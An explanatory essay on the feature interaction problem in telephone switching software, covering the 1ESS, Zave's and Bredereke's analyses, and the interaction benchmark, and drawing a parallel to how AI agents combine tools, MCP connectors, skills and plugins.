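# The feature interaction problem in telephone software as a precedent for AI tools and plugins

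## Telephone features and AI tools

The feature interaction problem is that software functions that work correctly on their own can change or defeat one another when they run in the same system. Telephone engineers encountered it early. Computers began to control telephone exchanges in the 1960s, which let telephone companies sell optional features in addition to the ordinary call. A subscriber might have one feature that announces a second caller during a conversation and another that sends callers elsewhere when the line is busy. Both work correctly on their own, but if both are switched on when a second call arrives, the exchange can follow only one of them.

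People now extend AI systems in much the same way. A language model can hold a conversation. Its users and their employers then add web search, access to a mailbox or instructions for drafting a contract, often from suppliers who have no contact with each other. The more closely these additions resemble telephone features, mainly in how they work, the more useful the telephone experience is here.

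### From wired logic to features for sale

In an electromechanical exchange, the rules for handling a call were built into the wiring. Each circuit performed one operation, and changing that operation often meant rewiring the circuit. The Bell System opened the No. 1 Electronic Switching System, or 1ESS, for commercial service at Succasunna, New Jersey, in May 1965. It kept its rules in a stored program of about 100,000 instruction words. According to a special issue of the Bell Laboratories Record (1965), the machine checked each customer's line every few milliseconds and compared its state with the state at the previous check. It acted only if the state had changed. When a customer lifted the receiver, for example, it consulted the program for the next step, which was to send dial tone.

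The program was stored on plug-in memory cards, so a new service needed new cards, whereas an older exchange needed new wiring and equipment. At Succasunna, 200 selected customers tried five optional services. With one of them, Abbreviated Dialing, a customer dialled a short code such as 113. The program recognised the prefix 11, found the full number in a stored list, wrote it into temporary memory in place of the code, and handled the call as though the customer had dialled every digit. Automatic Transfer, an early form of call forwarding, left a record in the same temporary memory, and the exchange checked that record whenever the customer received a call. Add-on let a customer bring a third person into a call by pressing the switchhook for less than 1.5 seconds, waiting for dial tone, then dialling 2 and the person's number.

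A telephone company also needed a way to mark lines so that it could sell a service to some customers and not others. The 1ESS had 1,024 "classes of service" for this purpose, about ten times as many as the No. 5 crossbar exchange, an electromechanical system from 1947. The *Record* said companies could add features "almost without limit", and it gave limits only for lines, telephone numbers and traffic.

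By 1982, when the Bell Labs paper *1A Voice Storage System* described a later round of additions, the trial services had become a commercial line called Custom Calling Services. It included Call Waiting, which was the most popular, Call Forwarding, Three-Way Calling and Speed Calling.

### A base and its features

Pamela Zave (1999), in *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction*, gave a compact scheme for software of this kind. She was then a researcher at AT&T. A description of such a system, she wrote, probably takes the form

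B + F1 + F2 + F3 . . .

B is the base description, in this case the plain telephone call, and each F is a feature module. The plus sign stands for whatever operation combines the modules into one running system. Unlike addition in arithmetic, this operation may give different results depending on how the modules are grouped. The description may be a set of requirements in ordinary language, a formal specification or the finished code.

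The scheme is attractive because a programmer can write F2 without opening F1. But neither module has to mention the other, so any interaction between them arises from how the plus sign combines them. Zave thought this made interactions hard to understand.

The way telephone companies organised the work made the problem harder. According to *Feature interaction*, a review of the field by Calder, Kolberg and colleagues (2002), features were added one at a time, at various stages in the life of the system, usually by different developers who tested each in isolation or with one particular service. By the early 1990s several companies were also involved. The industry was planning the "intelligent network", an architecture meant to speed up the introduction of new features where many suppliers compete. Cameron, Griffeth and colleagues (1993), in *A feature-interaction benchmark for IN and beyond*,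 called feature interaction a major roadblock to this network.

Subscribers, for their part, picked whichever features they wanted and could turn many of them on and off at will. Seven such features, each either on or off, already give 128 possible settings for a single line, and 16,384 for a call between two lines. The standard examples of interaction draw on a small stock of features, among them these:

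| Feature | What it does for its subscriber |
|---|---|
| Call Forwarding | Sends all incoming calls to another number that the subscriber has chosen |
| Call Forwarding on Busy | Does the same, but only while the subscriber's line is engaged |
| Call Waiting | Signals a second call during a conversation, so that the subscriber can answer it and put the first caller on hold |
| Originating Call Screening | Stops calls from the subscriber's own line to numbers on a list |
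| Call Blocking | Keeps calls from listed numbers from ringing the subscriber's phone, while the caller hears an ordinary ringing tone |
| Three-Way Calling | Lets the subscriber add a third person to a conversation |
| Voice Mail | Takes a message when the subscriber is busy or does not answer |

Three of these features (Call Forwarding on Busy, Call Waiting and Voice Mail) handle the same event, a call to a busy line. Originating Call Screening and Call Blocking are easy to confuse. Originating Call Screening restricts the calls that a line makes, as a parent or an employer might want, while Call Blocking restricts the calls that it receives.

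### How the problem got its name

Engineers recognised feature interaction as a problem well before it became a research field. *About Feature Interaction*, a page on Zave's website, says it was recognised as an important problem in telecommunications in the early 1980s. The phrase seems to go back to 1983. *Feature Interaction as a Satisfiability Problem* (Areces, Bouma and de Rijke, 1999) traces it to that year and to a large set of feature descriptions from Bellcore, the research company of the regional Bell telephone companies.

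Bowen, Dworack, Chow, Griffeth, Herman and Lin used the phrase in the title of a July 1989 paper, "The Feature Interaction Problem in Telecommunications Systems". Keck and Kuehn list it among the proceedings of a London conference on software for telephone switching. If the 1983 date is right, the term was already about six years old. At least two of the six, Nancy Griffeth and Yow-Jian Lin, were at Bellcore by 1993, when they worked on the benchmark with Cameron.

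Griffeth and Lin also chaired the first workshop on the subject, in St. Petersburg, Florida, in 1992. It was small, with invited talks and short papers but no formal proceedings. The series then moved between North America, Europe and Japan and reached its tenth meeting in Lisbon in 2009. The preface to that meeting's proceedings, from IOS Press (2009), dates the start of the study of features to the 1990s. The workshops did begin then, but the problem is older. The editors thought "feature interference" would have been a better name, since an interaction can be good as well as bad, but "feature interaction" was already established. By 2009 the series had widened from telephones to software of every kind.

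### How an AI agent calls a tool

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. A tool is a function the model can call to look things up or change things outside the conversation, such as a search or a file edit. An agent is a model that an application runs in a loop with tools.

The loop starts when the application assembles the text for the model to work from, which has to fit in the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once. The text contains the user's request and a list of the available tools, each with a name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it needs. The model then produces either a reply to the user or a call, with a tool's name and a value for each input. If it produces a call, the application runs the tool and adds the result to the text. The model processes the longer text, and the loop repeats until the model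 produces a reply.

Suppose a user asks when the refund policy last changed. The model finds a file search in its list of tools, calls it with the words "refund policy", and gets back three file names. It then calls a second tool to read the newest file and answers from its contents. The user didn't mention either tool. The model chose them by matching the request to their descriptions, and it based the second call on the result of the first.

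In the telephone exchange of 1965, a customer selected Abbreviated Dialing by dialling 113, and the program contained a routine for that prefix. With an agent, the person instead asks for an outcome, and the model infers which tool would achieve it. The wording of a tool's description is therefore part of how the tool works, because editing one sentence can change when the model calls the tool. Since all the descriptions and results share one context window, a tool's description can also affect a task even if the model never calls the tool.

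### Connectors, plugins, skills and MCP

People in the AI industry use several overlapping terms for what they add to a model. A connector links an AI system to an outside service or data store, such as a mail account or a company's document archive. It usually includes several tools, for example separate ones to search, read and send messages.

Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools on separate servers. The application gets the names and descriptions of a server's tools and gives them to the model along with those of its other tools. When the model calls one of the server's tools, the application sends the call to the server and returns the result to the model. A service that supports MCP can work with many AI applications without a custom connection to each. MCP defines how applications and servers exchange tool lists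 and calls, but not how a model should choose between two similar tools.

A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that tells an agent how to do one job. *One Skill Too Many* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study of skills in coding agents, lists as typical contents a team's format for proposing code changes, a release checklist and a safety rule. A capable model would not follow these unprompted. When a model opens a skill, it does the work itself, according to the text it has just read, whereas a tool call hands the work to a program.

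Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent and the main subject of the study, loads skills in two stages. The model first receives only each skill's name and description, and the application cuts the descriptive text at 1,536 characters per skill. The full instructions enter the context window after the model picks a skill whose description fits the request. This saves space, but the model chooses a skill before reading its rules. If a skill's full instructions forbid an action and its description doesn't mention the ban, the ban can't affect the choice.

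A plugin is an installable bundle that adds tools, skills or connectors to an AI system. Installing one plugin can add several skills to every project a developer works on. Skills also come from the team, which stores them with the project's code, and from the developer's home folder. Some projects copy in whole collections made by strangers.

Skills are the easiest of these additions to count, because many are in public code repositories. Yan and colleagues worked from a collection dated 18 July 2026 that held 55,698 distinct skills, in 105,302 copies across 20,947 repositories. They also cite an earlier study that gathered 138,133 skill files from 20,556 repositories, and another that found 42,447 skills in two marketplaces. These researchers' counts of published files are a poor measure of use, because many published skills may never run, and the personal skills and plugins that developers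 install rarely appear in public. Even so, the numbers are much larger than in telephony. In 1999 Areces and colleagues called the list of classical telephone features very long, and pointed to a catalogue with hundreds of entries.

In Zave's notation, B is now the model together with the application that runs it, and each added tool or skill is an F. The plus sign, which stands for how these are combined, has changed more than B or F. In a telephone exchange it was code, which engineers could inspect before subscribers used it. In an agent, part of it is still code, such as the rule that decides which of two skills with the same name takes effect. Much of the rest is done by putting descriptions together in the context window and letting the model choose, and Yan and colleagues note that its choice can differ from one run to the next. The people who added the tools and skills are mostly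 absent when they are combined. A team's skill and a developer's own skill for the same job can end up in one session without anyone having decided to combine them.

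## What a feature interaction is, and when it is a fault

Alice subscribes to Originating Call Screening and has put Carol's number on her screening list, so her line can't call Carol. Bob subscribes to Call Forwarding on Busy and has set it to forward his calls to Carol's number. Both features work. Then Alice calls Bob while he is on another call.

### One call, step by step

1. Alice dials Bob's number.
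2. The exchange compares Bob's number with Alice's screening list and finds no match, so the call goes ahead. If she had dialled Carol, the exchange would have blocked the call and played an announcement.
3. The call reaches Bob's line, which is busy.
4. Bob's forwarding feature replaces his number with Carol's.
5. The exchange now has to ring Carol or turn the call away.

If Alice's call to Bob is forwarded and Carol answers, Alice is talking to someone her line should bar. If the call is turned away, Bob's feature has failed to forward a call that came in while he was busy. Calder and colleagues use this case in their review and point out that either outcome compromises one of the features. A busy tone or a recorded message would not help, because Bob's feature is supposed to send the call to Carol.

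Neither feature has the information it needs to avoid the clash. Screening finishes at step 2, before Carol's number enters the call. Forwarding starts at step 4, and its task doesn't require checking the caller's list, which may be stored in another exchange. Calder and colleagues consider such interactions very difficult to detect, particularly because features can start at different stages of a call and in different places.

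Kolberg and Magill (2002), in *A pragmatic approach to service interaction filtering between call control services*, describe a close variant in which Bob forwards all his calls. They call the result a violation of screening and don't discuss it further. That description fits an exchange that checks the screening list only once, when the caller dials. But if an engineer protects Alice by repeating the check after forwarding, the exchange blocks the call and Bob's forwarding fails.

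### A formal test

Engineers can state the problem more exactly if they first write down what each feature guarantees. Calder and colleagues describe a test that ten of the approaches in their review share. It starts from two features that each work alone:

F1 ⊨ p1 and F2 ⊨ p2

It then asks whether the combination keeps both guarantees:

F1 + F2 ⊨ p1 ∧ p2 ?

If the answer is no, there is an interaction. The symbols mean the following:

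- F1 and F2 are the features, each running on top of the ordinary telephone service.
- p1 and p2 are properties, which are precise statements of what F1 and F2 guarantee.
- ⊨ means "satisfies": the property on the right is true of everything the system on the left can do.
- \+ combines the features into one running system, as in Zave's scheme.
- ∧ means "and", so the combined system has to satisfy both properties at once.

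For Alice's screening, p1 could be "no call from Alice's line ever connects to Carol". For Bob's forwarding, p2 could be "whenever Bob's line is busy, any incoming call is eventually forwarded to Carol". If Alice calls Bob while his line is busy, screening alone leaves her with a busy tone, which satisfies p1, and forwarding alone sends the call to Carol, which satisfies p2. With both features, the exchange can satisfy p1 by turning the call away or p2 by forwarding it, but not both, so the features interact.

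The word "any" in p2 causes the problem. *Feature Specification and Automated Conflict Detection* (Felty and Namjoshi, 2003) gives a very similar forwarding property, with letters in place of names, and requires it to hold for every possible caller. That includes Alice, although the person who wrote the forwarding feature knew nothing about her or her list.

The answer also depends on the wording of the properties. Suppose p1 is instead "the exchange refuses any attempt to dial Carol's number from Alice's line". Alice dialled Bob, so the combination now passes, although the program and the call have not changed. This narrower wording is quite close to Kolberg and Magill's description of the feature as a check of outgoing numbers against a list. Before running the test, someone has to decide which wording matches what Alice wanted.

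Felty and Namjoshi use a stricter definition, under which two features conflict only if no program could satisfy both properties. Calder and colleagues' test concerns one particular combination of the features, so an engineer might fix a failure by combining them differently. With the wider wording of p1, Alice's and Bob's features also conflict under Felty and Namjoshi's definition. Combining them differently won't help, so someone has to weaken a guarantee, for example by adding "unless the caller has barred Carol" to p2.

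The stricter test also depends on assumptions about what a reasonable telephone system does. Felty and Namjoshi assume, for instance, that the system never disconnects an established call. Without such assumptions, a program could satisfy hard-to-reconcile properties in absurd ways. They also warn that a conflict can be spurious because a property is too strong, in which case the property should be corrected.

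### Why a new feature can undo an old proof

A feature can clash with the plain telephone service as well as with other features. In the plain service, a caller who dials a busy line hears a busy tone, and an engineer could prove this. Once Bob has Call Forwarding on Busy, that statement can no longer be true of his line, because the feature exists to change what happens when the line is busy. Calder and colleagues say that new features nearly always require a change to the original service.

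Ordinary logic is monotonic, which means that adding a premise never cancels a conclusion. A theorem in geometry stays proved no matter how many axioms you add. Telephone features are non-monotonic, so a proof about the basic service, or about the service with one feature, applies only to that system, and adding another feature may make its conclusion false.

*Secrets of call forwarding* (Zave, 1995) gives a worked example, though Zave wrote it for another purpose. She put the rules for forwarding calls in tables, where the first row whose condition holds decides what happens. Each row therefore has an unwritten condition that no row above it applied. To add blocking features such as screening, she had to replace two of the tables, which grew from three rows to five and from five to seven. The old rows kept their wording, but each table now began with a row for screening, so all the rows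 below it applied in fewer cases. As a result, a call that reached an idle phone might not make it ring, as it always had under the original tables.

She had also proved that, with the original tables, the search for a destination always ends, as long as calls can't pass in a circle between subscribers and the settings don't change during the search. This should still hold after the change, because every row she added stops the call, but an engineer has to read the new rows to find that out.

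According to Calder and colleagues, Velthuijsen was the first to describe the difficulty clearly. He proposed using non-monotonic logics, which allow a new fact to cancel an old conclusion. Most researchers kept to ordinary logic and added special techniques. Hall, for example, separated the foreground of a feature's description from its background. Many apparent interactions were clashes between one feature's foreground and another's background, which he could discard as spurious.

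*Feature Specification and Refinement with State Transition Diagrams* (2014), by contrast, requires monotonicity, meaning that a feature may extend a system only if everything true of the old system stays true. Old proofs then remain valid, but the original description has to leave open whatever later features will settle. For example, Call Forwarding on Busy can be added to a description that requires only "some response" when the line is busy, but not to one that requires a busy tone. Two features conflict if each can extend the system alone but no system extends it with both.

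### Bugs, breakdowns and attacks

The formal test excludes a bug inside one feature, since each feature must satisfy its own property when it runs alone. If Alice dials Carol directly and the call goes through, her screening is broken, regardless of the features on Bob's line. *Causality in Configurable Software Systems* (2022) discusses Garvin and Cohen's definition, which covers only faults that necessarily arise from several features together. An engineer can check for an interaction by switching features off one at a time. If the fault remains when only one feature is on, the cause is in that feature or the underlying service. If the fault disappears when either of two features is switched off, the two are interacting.

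A hardware failure, such as a bad memory card, makes the exchange depart from its program. In the call from Alice to Bob, the exchange follows its program exactly, so it will do the same thing the next time Alice calls while Bob is busy, even if its hardware is replaced.

Feature interactions are hard to tell apart from attacks because the damage can look the same. *Learning Feature Interactions With and Without Specifications* (2021) describes an email system with encryption and forwarding. One person sends an encrypted message to a second, who forwards it to a third. The second person doesn't have the third person's key, so the message is forwarded as plain text, which violates the system's security property even though nobody attacked the system.

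Zave describes a similar case. Bob corresponds with Alice under an anonymous address, and a remailer forwards her messages to his real one. He then goes on vacation and turns on automatic replies. Alice's next message triggers a reply from his real address, and she learns who he is.

Features interact in the same way whether or not anyone means harm. In one of Zave's examples from 1995, a parent has barred calls to a certain number. A friend of the child sets their own phone to forward calls to that number, and the child calls the friend. This may be a coincidence, and it is an attempt to get round the ban only if the children planned it.

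### Interactions that people want

Zave defines a feature interaction as any way in which features modify or influence another feature in defining the system's overall behaviour. By this definition, an interaction need not be harmful. Zave complains that most of the literature assumes all interactions are bad, when some are helpful, and she says this point can't be overemphasised.

Her main example concerns busy treatments, the features that handle a call to a busy line. Each one has an action, a condition for using it and a priority. When several conditions hold at once, the exchange carries out only the action with the highest priority. Suppose Bob has Voice Mail and Call Waiting, and Call Waiting has the higher priority. When a second call comes in, the exchange signals Bob and Voice Mail does nothing, although it is described as taking a message in this situation. This is an interaction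 under the formal test, because Voice Mail's property fails, but it is also exactly what Bob wants.

The priority rule also saves work. Call Voice Mail's condition E1 and Call Waiting's E2. Without the rule, whoever added Call Waiting would have to open Voice Mail and change its condition to "E1 and not E2", then do something similar for every other busy treatment that ranks lower. With the rule, programmers can leave the older features alone. (Precedence is a design method in its own right, with problems of its own.)

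The formal test also misses some useful interactions. Zave describes a physician who calls patients from home, using a feature that shows them his professional number instead of his private one. When a patient calls back the next day, the call goes to the professional number, where a Find Me feature locates the physician, who has since left home. Both features keep their guarantees, so the test detects no interaction, but the patient could not have reached the physician this way with either feature alone.

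Makers of telephone systems plan for interactions and document them. Avaya's *Interactions for Call Forwarding*, part of a manual for office telephone systems, lists how forwarding behaves alongside other features. An attendant with the right override can ring a user's own phone even when the user has forwarded its calls. Automatic Callback, which retries a call later, is unavailable if the other extension is already forwarding. A callback requested before the forwarding began goes to the new destination.

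Fantechi, Gnesi and Semini's *Optimizing Feature Interaction Detection* defines the problem by the damage it does. The problem appears when features conflict in combination, and the conflict may end in a critical safety violation. Calder and colleagues allow that some interactions may be benign, but their review focuses on ways to detect, resolve or avoid interactions. Kolberg and Magill's method marks a pair of features as a potential problem if together they set up a different connection from the one intended. They leave the question of whether the change is desirable to a later stage of analysis.

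A practical reason to concentrate on conflicts is that an undetected fault is a bigger risk to a telephone company about to release a feature than an undocumented synergy. But a test that treats every broken guarantee as a fault also produces false alarms. If Bob had four busy treatments that could all apply to the same call, the test would report six conflicting pairs, even though the system would be working as designed in all six.

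Current teaching separates the two ideas, though imperfectly. Thüm's 2026 lecture slides, *Feature Interactions*, take their definitions from Apel and colleagues (2013), who call an interaction inadvertent if one feature influences another in an unexpected way. The slides simplify this to wanted and unwanted, but an unexpected effect is not always unwanted. For example, when screening stops a call, the recipient's phone never displays the caller's number. Perhaps nobody planned that, but it hardly matters because the phone didn't ring.

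### When the right answer depends on the reason

Zave's hardest case involves only one kind of feature, call forwarding. Alice forwards her calls to Bob, and Bob forwards his to Carol. The question is whether Carol's phone should ring when someone calls Alice.

Suppose Alice is on vacation and her secretary, Bob, is working at Carol's desk today. A call for Alice should go to Carol's phone, where Bob can answer it. Now suppose Bob is on vacation, his secretary, Carol, is taking his calls, and Alice has borrowed his office. A call for Alice should ring at Bob's phone, and sending it to Carol would be a mistake.

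Zave wrote in 1995 that experts usually had excellent arguments on both sides of questions like this, and concluded that the questions, put this way, had no right answers. She thought the name "call forwarding" covered two situations. In the first, which she called "follow me", subscribers expect to be somewhere unusual and want their calls to reach them there, so the new number stands for a telephone. In the second, "delegate", they expect to be unavailable and want someone else to answer, so the number stands for a person.

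She therefore split the three standard forwarding features (for all calls, a busy line and no answer) into five. There is no "follow me" version for a busy line, because a subscriber whose line is busy is at home using it. For each call, the exchange tracks which telephone is ringing and which subscriber the call is for. Bob's own forwarding applies to calls forwarded from Alice if her forwarding is of the delegate kind, but not if it is "follow me".

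She divided Do Not Disturb in the same way, into Do Not Ring, which keeps a particular telephone quiet, and Vacation Protection, which stops calls for a particular person. The table shows what then happens to a call for Alice that she has forwarded to Bob's number.

| Setting | Alice has delegated her calls to Bob | Alice is at Bob's phone |
|---|---|---|
| Do Not Ring on Alice's phone | Goes through | Goes through |
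| Do Not Ring on Bob's phone | Blocked | Blocked |
| Vacation Protection for Alice | Goes through | Blocked |
| Vacation Protection for Bob | Blocked | Goes through |

With either form of Vacation Protection, the right outcome reverses when Alice's reason for forwarding changes.

The formal test has the same ambiguity. Suppose the property of Alice's forwarding is "calls for Alice go to Bob". If "Bob" means his telephone, sending the call on to Carol's phone violates the property. If it means Bob himself, who is sitting at Carol's desk, sending the call there satisfies the property and stopping at his empty office violates it. The test gives a clear answer for each reading but doesn't determine which reading is correct.

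Whether the screening case is a fault also depends on the purpose of the feature. Zave thought the exchange should block a call if a barred number appears anywhere along its route, because people use screening out of distrust. She also considered a parent who screens calls only to avoid large phone bills. That parent could let the forwarded call through, since the household that set up the forwarding pays the extra charge, but she doubted that responsible parents would want this. If Alice did want it, p1 would become "Alice never pays for a call to Carol", and the combination would pass the test as long as Bob paid for the forwarded part.

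### What an automatic judge can decide

In cases like these, a program can't reliably judge from the record of a call whether features behaved correctly together. Suppose it gets a complete record of the call to Alice, including the number dialled, the forwarding settings and the phone that rang. With ordinary call forwarding, the record could be identical whether Alice is on vacation or in Bob's office, yet the right outcome differs. The program would give the same verdict in both situations, so it would be wrong in one of them. A faster program or more test calls would not help, because the record doesn't contain Alice's reason for forwarding.

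Zave's five features supply that reason. Subscribers choose between "follow me" and "delegate" when they set up forwarding, and they know then why they want their calls forwarded. She rejected the more direct approach of asking subscribers to settle each interaction themselves, because it seemed unreasonable to ask them questions that telecommunications experts could not answer. Her later *Ideal Address Translation* proposes general rules for features that change the addresses on a call, based on principles that balance conflicting goals and reduce ambiguity. A program could check rules like these, but only after people had decided how to balance the goals.

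Some outcomes are wrong whatever anyone intended. Zave says that inconsistencies between features are always bad, and so are violations of well-established principles of the whole system, though she says telecommunications has few such principles. An endless loop is probably one of these outcomes. In one of her examples, Alice's office number forwards to a mobility service, which sends each call to wherever she is. When she is in her office, the service sends the call back to the office number, which forwards it back to the service. A program could find this loop from the settings, without any information about Alice's intentions.

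For the remaining cases, a program can identify the combination and leave someone else to decide whether it is a fault. Kolberg and Magill designed their method for product managers and consultants who deal with customers, as well as for programmers. They thought only the consultants understood what customers needed.

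## Why features that work alone fail together

The clash between Alice's screening and Bob's forwarding appears twice in the benchmark that Cameron and colleagues published in 1993 and expanded in 1994. In one version, a second subscriber forwards the call, as Bob did. In the other, a single subscriber forwards her phone to the barred number and then calls her own number.

The expanded benchmark contains 22 numbered examples. Cameron and colleagues sorted them by cause because problems with the same cause may have the same solution. They also intended the collection to let anyone proposing a solution check how many of the examples it covers.

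### Two lists of causes

One of the benchmark's classifications groups its 22 examples by the number of users and network components involved. *Evaluation of a State-Based Model of Feature Interactions* (Au and Atlee, 1997) lists examples 1 to 5 as involving one user and one component, such as an exchange, and examples 6 to 8 as involving one user and several components. Examples 9 and 10 involve several users and one component, and examples 11 to 18, the largest group, involve several of both. The last four involve interactions between a customer's feature and the network's own systems, such as billing. An engineer who tested one subscriber's features on one exchange could therefore find only the first five.

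The other classification, by cause, has three main classes. Bredereke, in *Feature Orientation Considered Harmful?*, a talk from the University of Bremen, lists their subdivisions:

- Violated assumptions: a feature depends on something that another feature, or a change in the network, makes false. It may concern what a name or number refers to, what data are available, which organisation runs the equipment, who controls the call, or how the signals work.
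- Limited network support: telephones can send only a few different signals, and the parts of the network can pass only limited information to one another.
- Problems intrinsic to distributed systems: many machines act at once. They compete for resources, run separate copies of a feature with different settings, act in an unpredictable order, and carry out operations in several steps that another machine can interrupt.

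Zave gives eight common causes. The table pairs each with the nearest class in the benchmark, though the fit is only approximate.

| Zave's cause | Nearest class in the benchmark |
|---|---|
| A feature makes a particular exception to a more general feature | None |
| The people on a call have conflicting goals | None |
| Several features treat the same condition | None |
| One feature fills a role that another feature refers to | Violated assumptions |
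| A protocol designed for two parties serves more than two | Violated assumptions |
| A feature relies on technology that later changes | Violated assumptions |
| Features compete for a shared resource | Problems intrinsic to distributed systems |
| One signal has more than one meaning | Limited network support |

The first three rows have no match because they concern what the features are for, while the benchmark's classes mostly describe how the network works. The benchmark does include conflicts of this kind, such as when a subscriber has a display that shows who is calling and the caller has an unlisted number. Better equipment would not resolve this conflict. Bredereke suggests weakening one of the features, for instance by displaying 1-111-1111-1111 for every unlisted caller. Zave's list also has no entry for timing, although one of her examples depends on it.

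### An address with two meanings

Bob forwards all his calls to Carol, and Carol uses Call Blocking to block calls from Alice. When Alice dials Bob, his forwarding feature starts a second leg of the call, from Bob to Carol. In Zave's example, this leg carries Bob's address as its source because Bob is responsible for it. Carol's blocking feature checks the source against her list, doesn't find Bob there, and lets Alice's call through.

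Call Blocking works only if the source address belongs to the person who wants to talk. The forwarding feature uses that address to identify whoever is responsible for that part of the call. When a call is not forwarded, these are the same person, so testing either feature alone would not reveal the difference.

The substitution also breaks Call Return, which dials the source of a missed call. If Carol misses Alice's call and returns it, the exchange calls Bob, and his forwarding sends the call back to Carol.

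Changing the source address defeats Carol's block, but a rule against changing it would not prevent every failure. In Zave's remailer case, the remailer leaves Alice's address as the source of her message to Bob. Bob's automatic holiday reply goes directly to that address and reveals who he is, because the remailer can protect him only if his answers go back through it. If the remailer had substituted its own address for Alice's, it would have received the reply and could have hidden Bob's name.

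Bredereke traces the conflict between blocking and forwarding to the lack of a shared concept of who the caller is. Both features need one, but the intelligent network let engineers attach features only to the basic call, not to one another, so there was no good place to put it. He wrote a specification that kept the device, the person and the person's role separate, and blocking and forwarding no longer clashed. However, the specification now had two blocking features, one for devices and one for roles, which contradicted each other until he added another feature to reconcile them.

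### Twelve buttons and a hook

Credit-card calling lets people charge calls from any phone to their own account. After one call, the customer can press "#" to place another instead of hanging up and redialling the access code. Aspen, a voice mail service, also used "#". Subscribers calling from elsewhere dialled Aspen's number, listened to a prompt, pressed "#", and entered a mailbox number and passcode.

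Bredereke's *On Preventing Telephony Feature Interactions which are Shared-Control Mode Confusions* quotes the benchmark's account of a credit-card call to Aspen, a voice mail service. A regular Aspen user presses "#" without waiting for the prompt. If the card feature is still interpreting the keys at that point, it treats "#" as a request for a new call, and the customer never reaches the mailbox. Each feature works only if it alone responds to the keypad, and the customer can't tell when control passes from one to the other.

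An ordinary telephone has twelve buttons and a hook, so features have to share them. Bell's calling card and the Meridian voice mail system clashed over these shared controls. According to Bredereke's talk, Bell responded by adding a new signal, a press of "#" that lasts at least two seconds.

The hook causes similar trouble when a line has both Call Waiting and Three-Way Calling, because a brief press can mean either "answer the second call" or "add a third person". Alice might press it to add someone just after a new call has reached the exchange but before she hears the call-waiting tone. Even if the exchange follows a rule that Call Waiting comes first, she will be connected to a caller she didn't know about when she expected a dial tone.

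Features also share limited resources inside the network. Au and Atlee describe an exchange that gives each line one bridge, the device that call waiting and three-way calling both use to handle a second call. If Alice has used her bridge to accept a waiting call, she can't start a three-way call.

In another benchmark example, a pizza chain such as Domino's advertises one number, and a feature called Area Number Calling combines it with the caller's area to find the right branch. The exchange has to query a database to do this. Originating Call Screening also needs a query, to fetch the subscriber's list of barred numbers. Some exchanges limit the number of queries per call, perhaps to one, to guard against endless loops. Screening then uses the only query, so the exchange can't look up the branch and the customer can't order. Engineers could allow a second query, but a third feature that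 needed one would cause the same problem.

### Who controls the call

To use Three-Way Calling, a subscriber puts the second person on hold and dials the third. The feature that handles 911, the North American emergency number, prevents anyone from putting the operator on hold.

In one of the benchmark's examples, Alice wants to connect her distressed friend Bob to a 911 operator. If she calls Bob first, she can put him on hold, dial 911 and join the two calls. If she calls 911 first, she can't put the operator on hold, so she can't bring Bob in. Three-Way Calling relies on the subscriber being able to put any call on hold, which is possible for every call except one to 911. This is a clear case of the first cause on Zave's list, a particular exception to a general feature.

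Call Waiting can even interact with itself. Suppose Alice and Bob both have it, and Alice puts Bob on hold to talk to Carol. While he waits, Bob takes a call from Dave, which puts Alice on hold at his end. Bob then hangs up on Dave. Bob's Call Waiting still has Alice on hold, so the exchange should ring him back. He would answer and hear nothing, because Alice is busy with Carol. But Alice's Call Waiting treats Bob as a waiting caller who has hung up, so the exchange should leave his phone idle. Bredereke attributes this conflict to incomplete requirements, which leave programmers to choose one outcome when Bob may well expect the other.

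Some assumptions hold for years until the technology changes. Telephone companies assigned Call Waiting to a number, but a busy line triggered it. That made no difference while each number had its own line. Personal communication services then let two people register at the same phone, each with their own number. If one of them has Call Waiting and the other is on the phone, a call to the first person triggers a tone in the second person's conversation. The second person never subscribed to Call Waiting and probably doesn't know how to stop the tone.

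### Two requests that keep colliding

Zave's Call ASAP feature helps a subscriber reach someone who is often on the phone. It checks that the other person's phone is idle, then that the subscriber's is. It then rings the subscriber, rings the other person, and connects the two. If any step fails, it waits briefly and starts again.

While Alice is on another call, she and Bob each activate Call ASAP to reach the other. Once both phones are free, the two copies of the feature run at about the same moment, and each detects that both phones are idle. Alice's copy then rings Alice, and Bob's copy rings Bob. When each copy reaches its last step, the phone it needs is already in use. Both copies stop, wait, and try again with the same result. This can repeat indefinitely, even though both phones are idle between attempts.

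Call ASAP works only if a phone that was idle when checked is still idle when the call arrives. When only one copy is running, the phone nearly always is. The benchmark includes a similar case, in which Automatic CallBack (which rings a caller once a busy line is free) interacts with Automatic ReCall (which returns the last call received). In that case, the users decide after each failure whether to try again. Au and Atlee's program for finding interactions could not detect this interaction because their model left out how long each event lasts.

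### How much harm is on record

These examples involve lost privacy, failed calls, delays and unexpected charges. It is much harder to establish how often real subscribers had these problems.

Zave calls feature interactions a notorious source of software bugs, cost and schedule overruns, and unfortunate experiences for users. She worked at AT&T and was in a position to know, but she gives no figures and names no project that ran late. Her examples are undated and use the stock names Alice, Bob and Carol.

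According to Bredereke, people from the telephone industry wrote the benchmark, so its examples are probably realistic. But most are constructed scenarios about subscribers called A and B, and they don't show how often such interactions occur. The most alarming example is the emergency call. Bredereke says several other authors have presented a more dangerous version, in which the friend falls ill during the call and Alice consults the 911 operator, but then can't switch back to ask her friend what is wrong. Neither version reports an actual emergency.

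The benchmark's hotel billing example is closer to real events. Many hotels hired outside firms to charge guests for calls. Some of these firms' systems couldn't detect whether anyone had answered, so they treated any call that lasted beyond a fixed time as answered. Guests could pay for a call that only rang, or get a short conversation free. Cameron and colleagues describe this as a practice in the trade but don't say how many guests it affected.

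Bell's change to the "#" key is better evidence in one respect, since a company is unlikely to alter its product for a purely theoretical clash. Bredereke also reports one incident first-hand. A colleague had locked the keys of his mobile phone. When it rang, he could answer it because the lock didn't apply to the hook button, but he couldn't adjust the sound because the volume buttons were still locked.

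In the same paper, Bredereke looked for "mode confusions", cases in which a system is in one state and its user believes it is in another. He found 12 in eight of the benchmark's 22 examples. Most came from users' wrong ideas about how the system worked. He worked from the written examples and did not observe telephone users, so he identified where people could be confused but did not measure how many were.

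The field's research habits make independent evidence even scarcer. Calder and colleagues note that researchers mostly tested their methods on interactions they already knew about, and that companies were reluctant to discuss their own methods. A clash that appears in many papers may therefore come from a single scenario.

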